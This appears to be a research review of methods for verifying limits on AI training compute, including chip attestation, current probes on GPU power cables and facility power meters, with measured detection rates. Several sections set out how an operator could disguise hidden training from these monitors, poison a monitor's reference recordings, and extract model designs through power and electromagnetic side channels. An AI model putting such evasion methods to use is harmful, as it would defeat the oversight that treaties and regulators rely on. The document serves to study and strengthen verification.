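| Near-term | Workload classification that withstands evasion; customer identity checks; location checks by software; chip registers; attestation with commercial hardware | External limits on networking; wider controls on the chip supply chain |
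| Requires R&D | Meters that count operations on the chip; attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexHEG; attestation that withstands states | Off-switches built into chips; remote disabling; licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of a training run by several parties | Networking limits built into chips; remote disabling, for political reasons |

Of the mechanisms ready now, Ansari considers only inspection and power monitoring a strong fit for a treaty, and power monitoring by itself does not identify training. Much of the rest of what a treaty would need still "requires R&D". Domestic regulators have better options because they can work through cloud providers.

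Ansari proposes choosing the hardware according to who is being monitored. Chips like the H100 already count operations and network traffic. Adapting those counters would be the cheapest option but the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation with cooperative providers and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. Another option is to spread small security circuits across the chip. In one published design, 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that circuits so small leave enough room for defences against physical attack.

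Ansari also argues that protection need not be perfect. Against companies and criminal groups, it only has to make tampering more expensive than obeying the rule. States can afford laboratories that alter individual chips, but he thinks they could not alter thousands this way, so against states it is enough that tampering leaves evidence. He considers a flaw planted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

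A run of 10^26 FLOP on 30,000 H100s costs $140 million, or roughly $4,600 a chip. An attack that cost $1,000 a chip would add a little over a fifth to the bill, which a determined developer would pay. The protection would need to make tampering cost well above $1,000 a chip, or make discovery likely.

Whether physical attacks can scale is less settled than Ansari suggests. Altering the circuits inside a chip is slow, but an attacker may only need to change the parts around it. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. These conversions show that factories can modify graphics cards in bulk when the reward is high enough, although they didn't involve defeating a security enclosure.

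O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each new generation of chips could fix the vulnerabilities found in the last, forcing attackers to start again every two or three years. This would help most with enforcing rules about the largest models, because developers want the newest chips for them. It would do little to enforce a limit that developers could exceed with a few hundred older chips.

### Testing a chip without trusting it

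Monfared and colleagues assume that the operator may have altered both the host and the GPU, so that no reading or signature from either is reliable. The verifier instead relies on how long the chip takes to solve a problem.

1. The verifier builds a fresh puzzle from a random number and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip solves the puzzle and returns the answer.
3. The verifier checks the answer, which takes much less work than finding it, and notes how long the chip took. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer.

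The researchers tried three kinds of computing puzzle. In the first, the chip tries many inputs in parallel until one produces a suitable result. In the second, it repeats a calculation whose steps must be done in order, so extra processors don't speed it up. In the third, it multiplies very large matrices, which occupies the specialised circuits that do most AI computation. Running language models on the chip at the same time delayed the puzzle answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

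Solving times for the guessing puzzle vary widely because luck determines how soon the chip succeeds. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average, so the average of n attempts has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√n. With 300 attempts, the number used in several of the tests, that is about 6%. A verifier could easily see that a chip was doing half its work for someone else, but would struggle to notice if the share were only 10%. Solving times for the step-by-step puzzle varied much less.

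A fourth test checks memory. The verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with incompressible random data. At an unpredictable moment, it asks for a result that the chip can calculate quickly only if all the data is still there. In tests on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of this data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host machine's memory instead. A language model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit on the chip alongside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and made the answers noticeably slower.

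The memory test uses little power and hardly slows a model that fits in the space left over. But it fills 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100. An operator serving a large model to customers would need about four times as many chips to hold it, so the test is a poor way to monitor chips doing permitted work. It would be better suited to chips that their owner claims are idle, though it wouldn't reveal a job small enough to fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes. The computing puzzles leave more memory free, but they use power continuously and take processing time from customers.

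These experiments show that a verifier can learn whether a chip is busy without trusting the chip's own reports, but not that it can recognise training. The competing jobs in the load tests were all language models producing outputs, although Rahman and Tajdari cite the work as a study of detecting training. A chip slowed by a training run might look the same as one slowed by a chatbot. Monfared and colleagues present their results as indicators, not proof, and did not set thresholds or measure error rates.

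The verifier must also know which chip produced the answer. The researchers propose using small rounding differences between GPU models to confirm that it was the right kind of chip. These differences can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and the researchers accept that one may substitute for another. That would be a serious weakness in a data centre with thousands of identical chips. A verifier could challenge all the declared chips at once, so that none is available to substitute for another, but an undeclared chip could still be used.

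### Is a trustworthy monitor a backdoor?

A monitor that a chip's owner can't alter or switch off looks to the owner much like a backdoor. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for sale in China under American export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

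David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, went further in a blog post that August. He argued that built-in kill switches and backdoors would be a gift to hackers, and contrasted them with optional software that the user controls. The protections that Rahman and Tajdari call for would be hard to accept by that standard, because a dishonest user can falsify a monitor they control. An owner might still agree to give up that control, for example under a treaty that also bound its rivals.

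In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have given government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues write that concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption. They propose that an AI monitor should release only narrowly defined information, with the owner's knowledge and consent. If the monitor signed its reports without encrypting them, the owner could read each one before passing it on.

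Signed power readings can embarrass a chip's owner, but a remote off-switch would give the foreign government that controls it power over the owner's economy. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because states that import chips would resist giving such power to the few that produce them. Proposals that need only evidence of past use could omit the off-switch, which would probably make them easier to negotiate.

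Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be fully open source, so that rival governments can examine the design before relying on it. Open-source designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist. Chip companies may worry that publication would expose their secrets or help attackers, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing only the monitoring mechanism. This is easier when the mechanism runs on a small, separate guarantee processor than when it is spread throughout the GPU.

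A published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Inspectors could take chips apart and compare them with the design, but hidden alterations become harder to recognise as chips become more complex. Inspectors would also have to find an altered chip if the manufacturer had changed only a few rather than all of them. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all the governments involved to be able to monitor the supply chain of the enclosures and guarantee processors.

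Updates raise a harder problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might require new firmware about every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever approves the updates could then stop the chips by doing nothing. Requiring several governments to approve each update would prevent any one of them from changing the rules alone. But if every government had to agree, any one of them could halt the chips within months. A majority vote would avoid that, but the rules could then change against the wishes of a government in the minority. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the open questions for any scheme of shared approval.

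A probe that the verifier clamps around a chip's power cable can't send commands to the chip or block its work, so it avoids the most serious of these objections.

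## What can a sensor on the chip's power supply show?

Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU's current with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around a power cable without cutting it. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, which induces a small voltage in the coil:

voltage = M × rate of change of the current,

where M is a constant for a given coil. The probe's electronics add up the voltage over time to recover the current, and the verifier's own equipment records the result.

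The probe registers only changes in current, because a steady current induces no voltage in it. It responds to fluctuations between 34 Hz and 30 MHz. Slower patterns, such as a training step that repeats once a second, still appear as a rise and fall in the strength of the faster fluctuations. But the probe can't measure the chip's total energy use, so its readings alone aren't enough to estimate how much computation a run took.

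Unlike the chip's own counter readings, the coil's readings never pass through the host machine, so the operator's software can change them only by changing what the chip does. But the operator owns the building and could try to physically tamper with the coil or the recorder. Gargiulo and Kulp write that a deployed probe would need tamper-resistant protection and its own regulation. A probe should be easier to protect than a GPU, because the verifier can build the probe and its enclosure doesn't have to let hundreds of watts of heat escape.

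### Recognising training from its current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, on one H200. Each model did inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before it updates the parameters. They recorded each model ten times on each of these four jobs, which produced 680 five-second traces. Another 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip.

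Like Rahman and Tajdari's detector, theirs uses two random forests in sequence. The forests use 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the current. Most of the features describe how the signal is spread across frequencies.

The detector correctly classified 97% of the traces from models that the researchers had left out of its training data. Labeling every trace "training" would have been correct 55% of the time.

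The clearest sign of training is the parameter update, when the current dips briefly after staying fairly level during the forward and backward passes.

The detector can work with far fewer samples than the ten million a second that the probe takes. When the researchers kept only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell to just under 95%. Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. At two bytes a sample, probes on 30,000 chips would produce about 52 million gigabytes a day at the full rate and about 200,000 gigabytes at the lower one. A verifier could realistically process the smaller amount on site.

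The experiment behind the 97% figure used only prefill for inference, so it did not test whether the detector could recognise a model generating an answer. Every training trace also contained at least one complete parameter update. In a run like Llama 3's, with about six seconds between updates, many five-second windows would contain no complete update, so a verifier monitoring large runs would need longer windows.

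### How much does a disguise cost?

Gargiulo and Kulp then changed the training to look more like inference, using four classes of disguise on all 17 models, which gave them another 680 traces. They tested three versions of the detector. They trained the first on undisguised work only, the second on undisguised work plus every disguise except the one being tested, and the third on examples of every disguise, but none from the model being tested.

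They also compared the chip's training speed under each disguise with its speed during full fine-tuning of the same model. Speed fell by 28.1% to 69.3% across the four models for which they report it. A run that loses a share p of its speed takes 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as long, so these losses make a run 1.39 to 3.26 times as long.

| Class of disguise | Detected, trained on undisguised work only | Detected, disguise held out | Detected, model held out | Running time |
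|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the parameter update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.4–2.3 times |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 1.6–1.7 times |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 1.9–2.3 times |
| Decoy inference with LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 1.5–3.3 times |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 1.5–3.3 times |

The detection figures are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models, while the running times show the range over four models.

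The first three rows matter most for a compute threshold on new models, because developers can't build new models with LoRA. The disguises in those rows would stretch the 96-day run of 10^26 FLOP to between 134 and 219 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra time would cost $54 million to $180 million. A government could afford that, but it would gain very little concealment, because the detector caught at least 99% of these disguises even when it had no examples of them.

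These losses are only a rough guide to those in a frontier run. Breaking up the update reduced training speed by 56% on the smallest of the four models but only 28% on the largest, so the reduction might be smaller still on a much bigger one. Four models are too few to establish that, and the largest also has a different design. An operator who used paying customers' requests in place of decoys would earn money from some of the lost computing. But LoRA normally runs much faster than full fine-tuning, so compared with undisguised LoRA, the LoRA disguise wastes more computing than the table suggests.

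The 48–88% interval for disguised LoRA is worryingly wide. For an average over 17 models, it implies a standard deviation between models of about 42 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 47 that is possible with an average of 68%. The detector therefore probably caught disguised LoRA almost every time on some models and almost never on others. Watching for longer would not help with the models on which it almost never caught it.

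To catch more of this disguise, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches each trace for the brief dip that marks a parameter update. The forests average over the whole five seconds, so a single short update hardly changes their features. The rule raised detection of the held-out disguise to at least 98%, but it also added 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on recordings that the researchers hadn't used to set it. A chip produces 17,280 five-second windows a day, so the rule would add about 430 false flags per chip per day unless the verifier also required several flags in a row.

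The 98% also doesn't measure how well the rule would detect an unknown disguise. The researchers set the rule's threshold using undisguised recordings, but they designed the rule after finding that the forests missed disguised LoRA. An evader who knew about the rule would try to hide the dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that faster sampling makes this kind of evasion much harder, based on a comparison of their results with the 42.6% that Rahman and Tajdari's counter-based detector achieved against LoRA. They may be right, but the 42.6% was for a white-box evader, and nobody has yet tried a white-box disguise against the current probe.

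### Recording what is allowed

Scher and Thiergart doubted that a classifier trained on the verifier's own examples would work against a state, partly because the state might use different models, software or even chips. In their hypothetical example, training used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference used 20%. Slowing training to match inference would make it take twice as long, and a state might accept that.

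*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* proposes a signature check, in which the verifier learns what the permitted work looks like. An evader would then have to imitate one particular inference job, which is harder than just not resembling training.

1. The operator declares which workloads a chip will run.
2. Inspectors watch the chip run each one, with enough access to its code to be sure of what it is doing, and record the current.
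3. The verifier's software learns what these recordings look like. It then uses a second set of recordings of permitted work to set a threshold for how unusual a window has to be before it is flagged.
4. The inspectors give up their access to the code, but the probe keeps recording. If enough windows in a short period exceed the threshold, the software raises an alarm and the verifier asks for an explanation.

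For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Tom Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. He found no earlier experiment that had tried to verify declared workloads with a sensor outside the chip. The permitted states were prefill, decode and idle. The prohibited work included ordinary training and five classes of disguised training, such as alternating training with permitted inference or running both at once.

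His software used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual window ends up by itself after fewer splits than a typical one.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from a separate day, in which he had alternated training with permitted inference. The day contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, and the check caught all of them. The median delay was 3.0 seconds. (The delay covers only episodes that set off a new alarm, since 47 of them began while an alarm was already on.)

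There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly 95% of that time. It spent only about 28 minutes on decode, with no false alarms, and the test day included no permitted prefill. With so little data, the true false alarm rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,400 alarms an hour across 30,000 chips. A verifier looking for a large training run could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised them together. That would remove most random errors, but a routine software update might change the current on thousands of chips at once.

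An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, ordinary computing jobs that weren't on the list kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged every window of a training run that threw away all its parameter updates and so could not have produced a model. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. Such a monitor suits a rule requiring operators to declare everything they run, but it would be impractical for a cloud provider whose customers start new kinds of work every day.

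### What happens when the reference recording is wrong?

The signature check depends on its reference, which is two separate groups of recordings that the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. The first is used to train the software to recognize permitted work, and the second to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when something is missing from the recordings, or when an operator trains a model while they are being made.

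| State of the reference | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| A permitted workload missing from both sets | Still flagged | Almost constant alarm while that workload runs |
| A permitted workload missing from the teaching set only | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training mixed into either set | Some or all of it missed | No increase in alarms |

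When a permitted workload is missing from both sets, the failure is obvious to the verifier. With only decode in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. The monitor is useless in this state, but the verifier can record the missing workload.

A reference can also fail without any visible sign, even if nobody has cheated. When Kimpson left idle recordings out of the teaching set but kept them in the threshold set, the software scored idle chips as highly unusual and raised the threshold until it no longer flagged them. Hidden training then fell below the threshold too, so the monitor missed every episode. Like a working monitor, it raised no alarms on permitted decode.

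An operator can deliberately cause the same kind of failure by including training runs in either set. Training runs in the threshold set raise the threshold, while those in the teaching set make the software treat training as normal. Neither change increases false alarms on permitted work, and either may reduce them, so a lack of false alarms is not evidence that the monitor works.

The main protection is to have inspectors witness and control the recording session, so the operator has no chance to add training to it. The inspectors must know what the chip is running during the session, before they have the tool they are building to identify its workload. They need that knowledge only for the length of the recording, so they can use methods that no operator would accept permanently, such as reading the code.

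The recordings should also cover more than one day. A reference based on a few minutes of one decode run wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the decode on other days. The full reference, drawn from several sessions, flagged only five of 850 decode windows over five days, each the first window of its run.

The inspectors would see some of an AI developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site, with limited contact with their own country, until the secrets were out of date, which could take months or a couple of years. They would also have to return whenever the operator introduced a workload with a different signature. Their access could still be limited, because the current should look much the same whatever users ask about. Inspectors could watch a model answer questions about sport without seeing any about national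 security.

After the recording, the verifier can test whether the monitor still works by having the chip run known training and checking whether the software flags it. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, while the monitor with idle recordings in the wrong place flagged only 0.17% of it, so a single test would have exposed it.

However, the verifier needs test cases that are as hard to recognise as the training an evader might hide. With one corrupted reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguise that most resembled permitted work, so a test using only ordinary training would have missed the problem. The signature check can learn without examples of disguised training, but the verifier still needs such examples to find out whether the check works.

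Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. A country dismantling warheads doesn't want inspectors to see how they are built. One solution is to measure the radiation from a warhead that everybody accepts as real and compare each later item with that template. But if the country supplies a fake as the template, later fakes will match it, so the hard part, as Kimpson notes, is showing that the template item is authentic.

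For warheads, inspectors can choose an item from a deployed missile, where a country would be unlikely to keep a fake. They have no equivalent for AI chips, because a chip can switch from inference to training in a moment, and choosing one at random doesn't show what it will run during the recording. The templates also go out of date because operators constantly change their models and software, whereas a warhead design may stay in service for decades.

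### Is it better to recognise training or to recognise permitted work?

Kimpson compared the signature check with classifiers of Gargiulo and Kulp's design. One that he trained on recordings from the monitored chip, including recordings of the permitted work, did almost as well as the signature check. It also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode, and in its worst run on one class of disguise it detected only 76% of the windows.

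The results were much worse when the classifier was trained on other researchers' traces. Kimpson rebuilt both of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published traces and applied them to his own. The detector trained on disguises caught every run that combined training and inference, but it also flagged all of the permitted prefill as training. The detector trained without disguises flagged 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one of the three hidden runs.

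This is surprising because all of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples were prefill. Kimpson used the same type of GPU and probe but a different model and different software, which apparently sufficed to make permitted prefill look like training. Some of the difference may come from the measurements. Kimpson sampled more slowly and without the filter used for Gargiulo and Kulp's traces, and his rebuilt detector was 91% accurate on those traces, compared with the 97% they reported. But a regulator's equipment would also differ from the laboratory equipment used to train its classifier.

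The failure matters because a verifier couldn't have predicted it. Both rebuilt detectors recognised ordinary training every time and never flagged decode, so they would have passed a simple acceptance test. Kimpson recommends testing detectors on permitted workloads they have no examples of, as well as on new disguises.

Having recordings from the monitored chip seems to matter more than which of the two methods a verifier chooses. With those recordings, a verifier can use both. The signature check would flag anything undeclared, and a classifier trained on the same chip could help decide which alarms to investigate first. In Kimpson's tests, that classifier did not flag the undeclared non-AI jobs that the signature check flagged continuously.

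### From one card to a data centre

Both studies used an H200 card that the engineering company Amodo Design hosts for security research. Rahman and Tajdari's counter-based detector transferred well between nine types of GPU, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that detectors based on current traces do too.

The models were also small. Kimpson's had 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than the largest Llama 3 model. Neither study included training across several GPUs, which might be easier to recognise or might make it harder to tell one chip's work from the rest.

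Attaching the probes would be a problem in many data centres. The card in these experiments has its own power cable. The GPUs in most large training clusters are modules that plug into a shared circuit board, with no separate cable for a coil to close around. A probe on the server's supply would measure eight GPUs at once, and Kimpson lists this among the things he didn't test. (The coil also misses any current that the card draws through its slot in the server.)

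A verifier would need tens of thousands of probes to cover a frontier cluster, and Scher and Thiergart think mass-producing them could take from months to a couple of years. Probes on a random sample of chips would be cheaper, but the operator could see which chips had them and train on the others. One meter on the building's supply would cover every chip, and Kimpson and colleagues have simulated that approach.

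The most important gap is that neither study tested an evader who adapts. Gargiulo and Kulp chose four disguises and Kimpson chose five, and none of the disguises changed in response to the detector's results. Kimpson also left out disguised LoRA, which had been the hardest for both earlier detectors to catch. His threshold of 0.629 left little margin for error. Permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and the hidden run that looked most like permitted work never scored below 0.658. A developer who could practise against a copy of the monitor would need to lower that score by only about 0.03 to get under the threshold.

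Kimpson's permitted work was also much simpler than a real operator's. It consisted of one model doing two kinds of inference, plus an idle chip. A cloud company might serve dozens of models with constantly changing numbers of users. Each workload added to the permitted list would widen the range of acceptable signals and probably make it easier to hide other work among them. Nobody has measured how quickly the check gets worse as the list grows.

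### What else the current reveals

A signal that distinguishes training from inference also contains information that developers want to keep secret. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack that led NVIDIA to recommend switching off some counter readings. The attack used a GPU's power and temperature, read only seven times a second for two minutes, to identify a model's family with an average accuracy of over 89%. It also identified the model's numbers of layers and attention heads (parts that relate the tokens in a text to one another) correctly every time. The models were small and public, so the attack mostly matched a signal against a list of known designs. A secret frontier model would not be on the list, though an observer might still learn something about its size.

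Other researchers have picked up such signals without touching the chip's software. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a GPU's magnetic signal to work out the design of the network running on it. Xiao, Feng and colleagues report that their attack, ModelSpy, can extract a network's complete design from several metres away.

The parameters themselves are harder to obtain. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed an antenna a metre from a consumer GPU, with a sheet of glass in between, and found that the GPU's radio emissions depended on the parameters of a small language model. The emissions clearly showed how many tokens the model generated and the effect of how many requests it handled at once. But to recover a single parameter, they needed two million recordings and assumed they already knew the seven parameters before it.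 They say that extracting a full model is still hard and that the attack from a distance is not yet practical. LoRA adapters may be at more risk, because an attacker who has the public base model needs only the small set of added parameters.

Users' text could leak as well. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, known as experts. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed text from which experts each token was sent through. Kulp also leads a project that attaches sensors to a data-centre GPU to try to steal prompts, answers and parameters, according to the *Gabriel Kulp* page of MATS, a research training programme. An operator asked to accept a current probe could reasonably cite this work as grounds to object, since the equipment is much the same.

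The two sides could negotiate a limit on the sampling rate. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector still worked at 38,000 samples a second, whereas Horvath and colleagues took 20 billion a second when they extracted parameters from close range. A probe built to record only slow changes should therefore protect the parameters while still detecting training. It would do less to hide the model's design, since Energon needed only seven readings a second to infer it. Protecting the design would require keeping the recordings on site, in equipment that both sides had inspected and that released only alarms.

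## What can a facility's power meter prove?

A power meter on a building's supply covers every chip inside, but it gives only one reading at a time for the whole site. It is much better at showing a verifier whether a large training run is under way than how much undeclared computation could be hidden there.

### The rhythm of a large training run

The chips in a large training run pause together to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls once per training step. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, describes an H100's draw falling by 80% almost instantly when the chips start to communicate. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), inference should cause smaller swings because fewer servers work in sync.

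Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a working data centre, so they simulated one. A main training run accounted for 90% of the site's peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaced the main run and the small jobs remained. The detector had to distinguish the two cases using five minutes of power readings.

The simulated training follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), built to study how AI affects the electricity grid. Each training step lasts between about 0.7 and 2 seconds. The chips calculate for 55–80% of that time, and power falls by about 30% while they exchange results.

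The rhythm in a training run's power draw is harder to find because it drifts. Each step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues adapted their Viterbi tracker from a method that astronomers use to search for gravitational waves from spinning neutron stars, whose frequency also wanders.

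1. It cuts the five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is high for a frequency that stands out from the others.
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The score of a path is

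   (sum of the contrasts − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

5. It reports training if the best score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that only 1% of the records without the main run would exceed it.

Moving to a neighbouring frequency lowers a path's score as much as a 2.7-fold drop in signal strength in one frame. The best path therefore follows a lasting change in the rhythm but usually not a brief burst of noise. There are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to check individually, so the Viterbi algorithm works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path ending at each frequency.

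Every record has a best path, even if that path only links random peaks. One simulated inference record scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

The tracker detected all 200 simulated training records when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% at the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looked for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

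These results apply to steps of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, the range the tracker searches. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives step times of one to ten seconds for language-model training on H100s, and the published Llama 3 figures work out to about six seconds. The tracker would need longer frames to find steps that long.

### What sort of meter does the verifier need?

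The main tests used 20 readings a second. When Kimpson and colleagues varied the rate, detection stayed near 100% down to two readings a second but fell to 33% at one. At two readings a second, a rhythm faster than once a second appears at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker can still find it. If the meter filters out these faster rhythms before taking readings, it needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

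Each reading must also average the power over no more than about half a second. If power rises and falls once a second, a one-second average always covers one full cycle, so the readings barely change. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging, even at 20 readings a second.

Ordinary data-centre equipment measures power too slowly for this, so the verifier would have to install its own meter. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The power supplies in its racks average their readings over one second, and Meta's monitoring system logs a value only every few seconds.

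### What does it cost to hide the rhythm?

Kimpson and colleagues assumed an evader who knows how the tracker works, where its threshold is and what kind of meter the verifier uses. They simulated eight classes of disguise at 46 settings. The tracker still caught at least 95% of the five-minute records at 43 of those settings.

Adding idle time between steps was one of the partial successes. It hid at most 24% of the records, and hiding that many made training take about 2.6 times as long.

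Varying the amount of work in each step was a more effective disguise. The researchers simulated 200 day-long runs with each of two forms of it.

| Form of the disguise | Five-minute records hidden | Runs caught within an hour | Within six hours | Within a day | Extra computation for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper form | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Costlier form | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |

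Neither form slows the chips down. The cost is that the model learns less from the same computation, because larger batches bring diminishing returns. In the standard approximation that Kimpson and colleagues use, one update on a batch of B examples makes

B ÷ (B + N)

of the progress that an ideal update would make, where N depends on how noisy the gradients are. Two batches of size N each achieve half of an ideal update, or 1.0 in total. If the same examples are in batches of 1.75N and 0.25N, the total is only about 0.84. Uneven batches therefore waste data and computing power.

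The researchers measured the loss by training a model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. An operator who had to do 93% more computation would need 185 days for a run that would otherwise take 96. On 30,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, the extra time would cost about $130 million. The more expensive form would extend the same run to almost a year.

These overheads may not hold for a frontier model, which could be more than 10,000 times larger. Even in the small test, better training settings reduced the 93% overhead to 81%. For the form with the higher overhead, the approximation predicted an extra 163%, well below the measured 267%. That prediction ranged from 53% to 184% depending on the value of N. A frontier developer would know its value of N, but a verifier might not.

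### Watching for a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute record would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the records into one running total for each site. For each new record, the verifier calculates p, which is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated records without the main run that scored at least as high. It then multiplies the running total, which starts at 1, by

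1 ÷ (2√p).

A record with a p of 0.01 multiplies the total by five, while one with a p of 1 halves it. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. If the records are independent, this keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1% per site however long the verifier watches. The verifier raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the main run.

Longer observation alone can't be relied on to catch every disguised run. The lower-overhead disguise left 27% of records detectable overall, but 26 of the 200 runs still went undetected all day, because the disguise's success depended largely on the run's rhythm, which didn't change during the day. For 25 of those runs, the running total didn't tend to grow, so this test wouldn't have caught them however long it ran.

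The simulation also drew those rhythms at random, whereas a real operator might test its disguise before starting and proceed only if it worked. The 87% detection rate would then be too high. A more sensitive version of the tracker, which adds up the evidence from all paths rather than taking the best one, raised detection of the lower-overhead disguise from 28% to 36% of records, but still missed most of them.

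### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Data centres have a legitimate reason to hide the rhythm in their power draw, because large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *EasyRider* reports that some new data-centre projects have been refused permission because of these risks. It proposes a rack power supply that would spread an abrupt 80% drop in power over tens of seconds.

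Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest that the verifier could handle such storage by putting a meter between it and the chips, or by metering the storage itself, since it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to be there too, and the verifier loses much of the convenience of a single meter for the building.

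Meta instead used software to smooth its power draw. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software completely removed the power pulses that training caused across the site, and reduced performance by less than 3%. Moving the meter wouldn't help against smoothing that takes place on the chips.

This result weakens but doesn't refute the claim that hiding training from a power meter is expensive. Meta smoothed its power use to protect its power supply, and nobody has run the tracker on the smoothed readings. A rhythm too faint to matter to the grid might still be detectable. The simulated disguises included a form of smoothing, and the tracker flagged every record disguised that way. Testing the tracker at a site like Meta's would help settle the question, and would use real training instead of simulations.

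Even if the smoothing did defeat the tracker, a verifier couldn't treat its use as evidence of cheating, because grid operators may want every large site to install it. A treaty that relied on power meters would have to specify what smoothing it allowed and where the meters had to go.

### A rhythm is not proof of training

Other kinds of work can have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that produced no trained model:

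- a training program that throws away every update
- a program that calculates gradients without using them
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches back and forth
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts.

Three classifiers had separated ordinary training from inference perfectly. In tests on the five loads, each classifier labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time.

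If two jobs produce the same readings, any method that uses only those readings will classify them the same way, so a better classifier wouldn't solve this. Even the probe-based check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which sampled a single chip's supply current almost 200,000 times a second, couldn't show whether a run kept its updates.

An honest operator's ordinary work can look like training if it happens to be regular. For example, running a model over a large batch of stored documents repeats the same operations many times. The hardware can also add regular patterns to the power draw, and the researchers found one on a real A100 that came from the card's power management. Evaders have little reason to make innocent work look like training on purpose.

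The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to inference like that in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues made the test harder in one respect by giving inference larger overall power fluctuations than training within the range the tracker searches. But they also made those fluctuations irregular, and the tracker relies on that irregularity to tell inference from training. A verifier would have to measure the false-alarm rate at each site during a period when it knew no training was taking place. It could also list the rhythms that the site's equipment produces and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do, though an operator who knew the list might exploit it.

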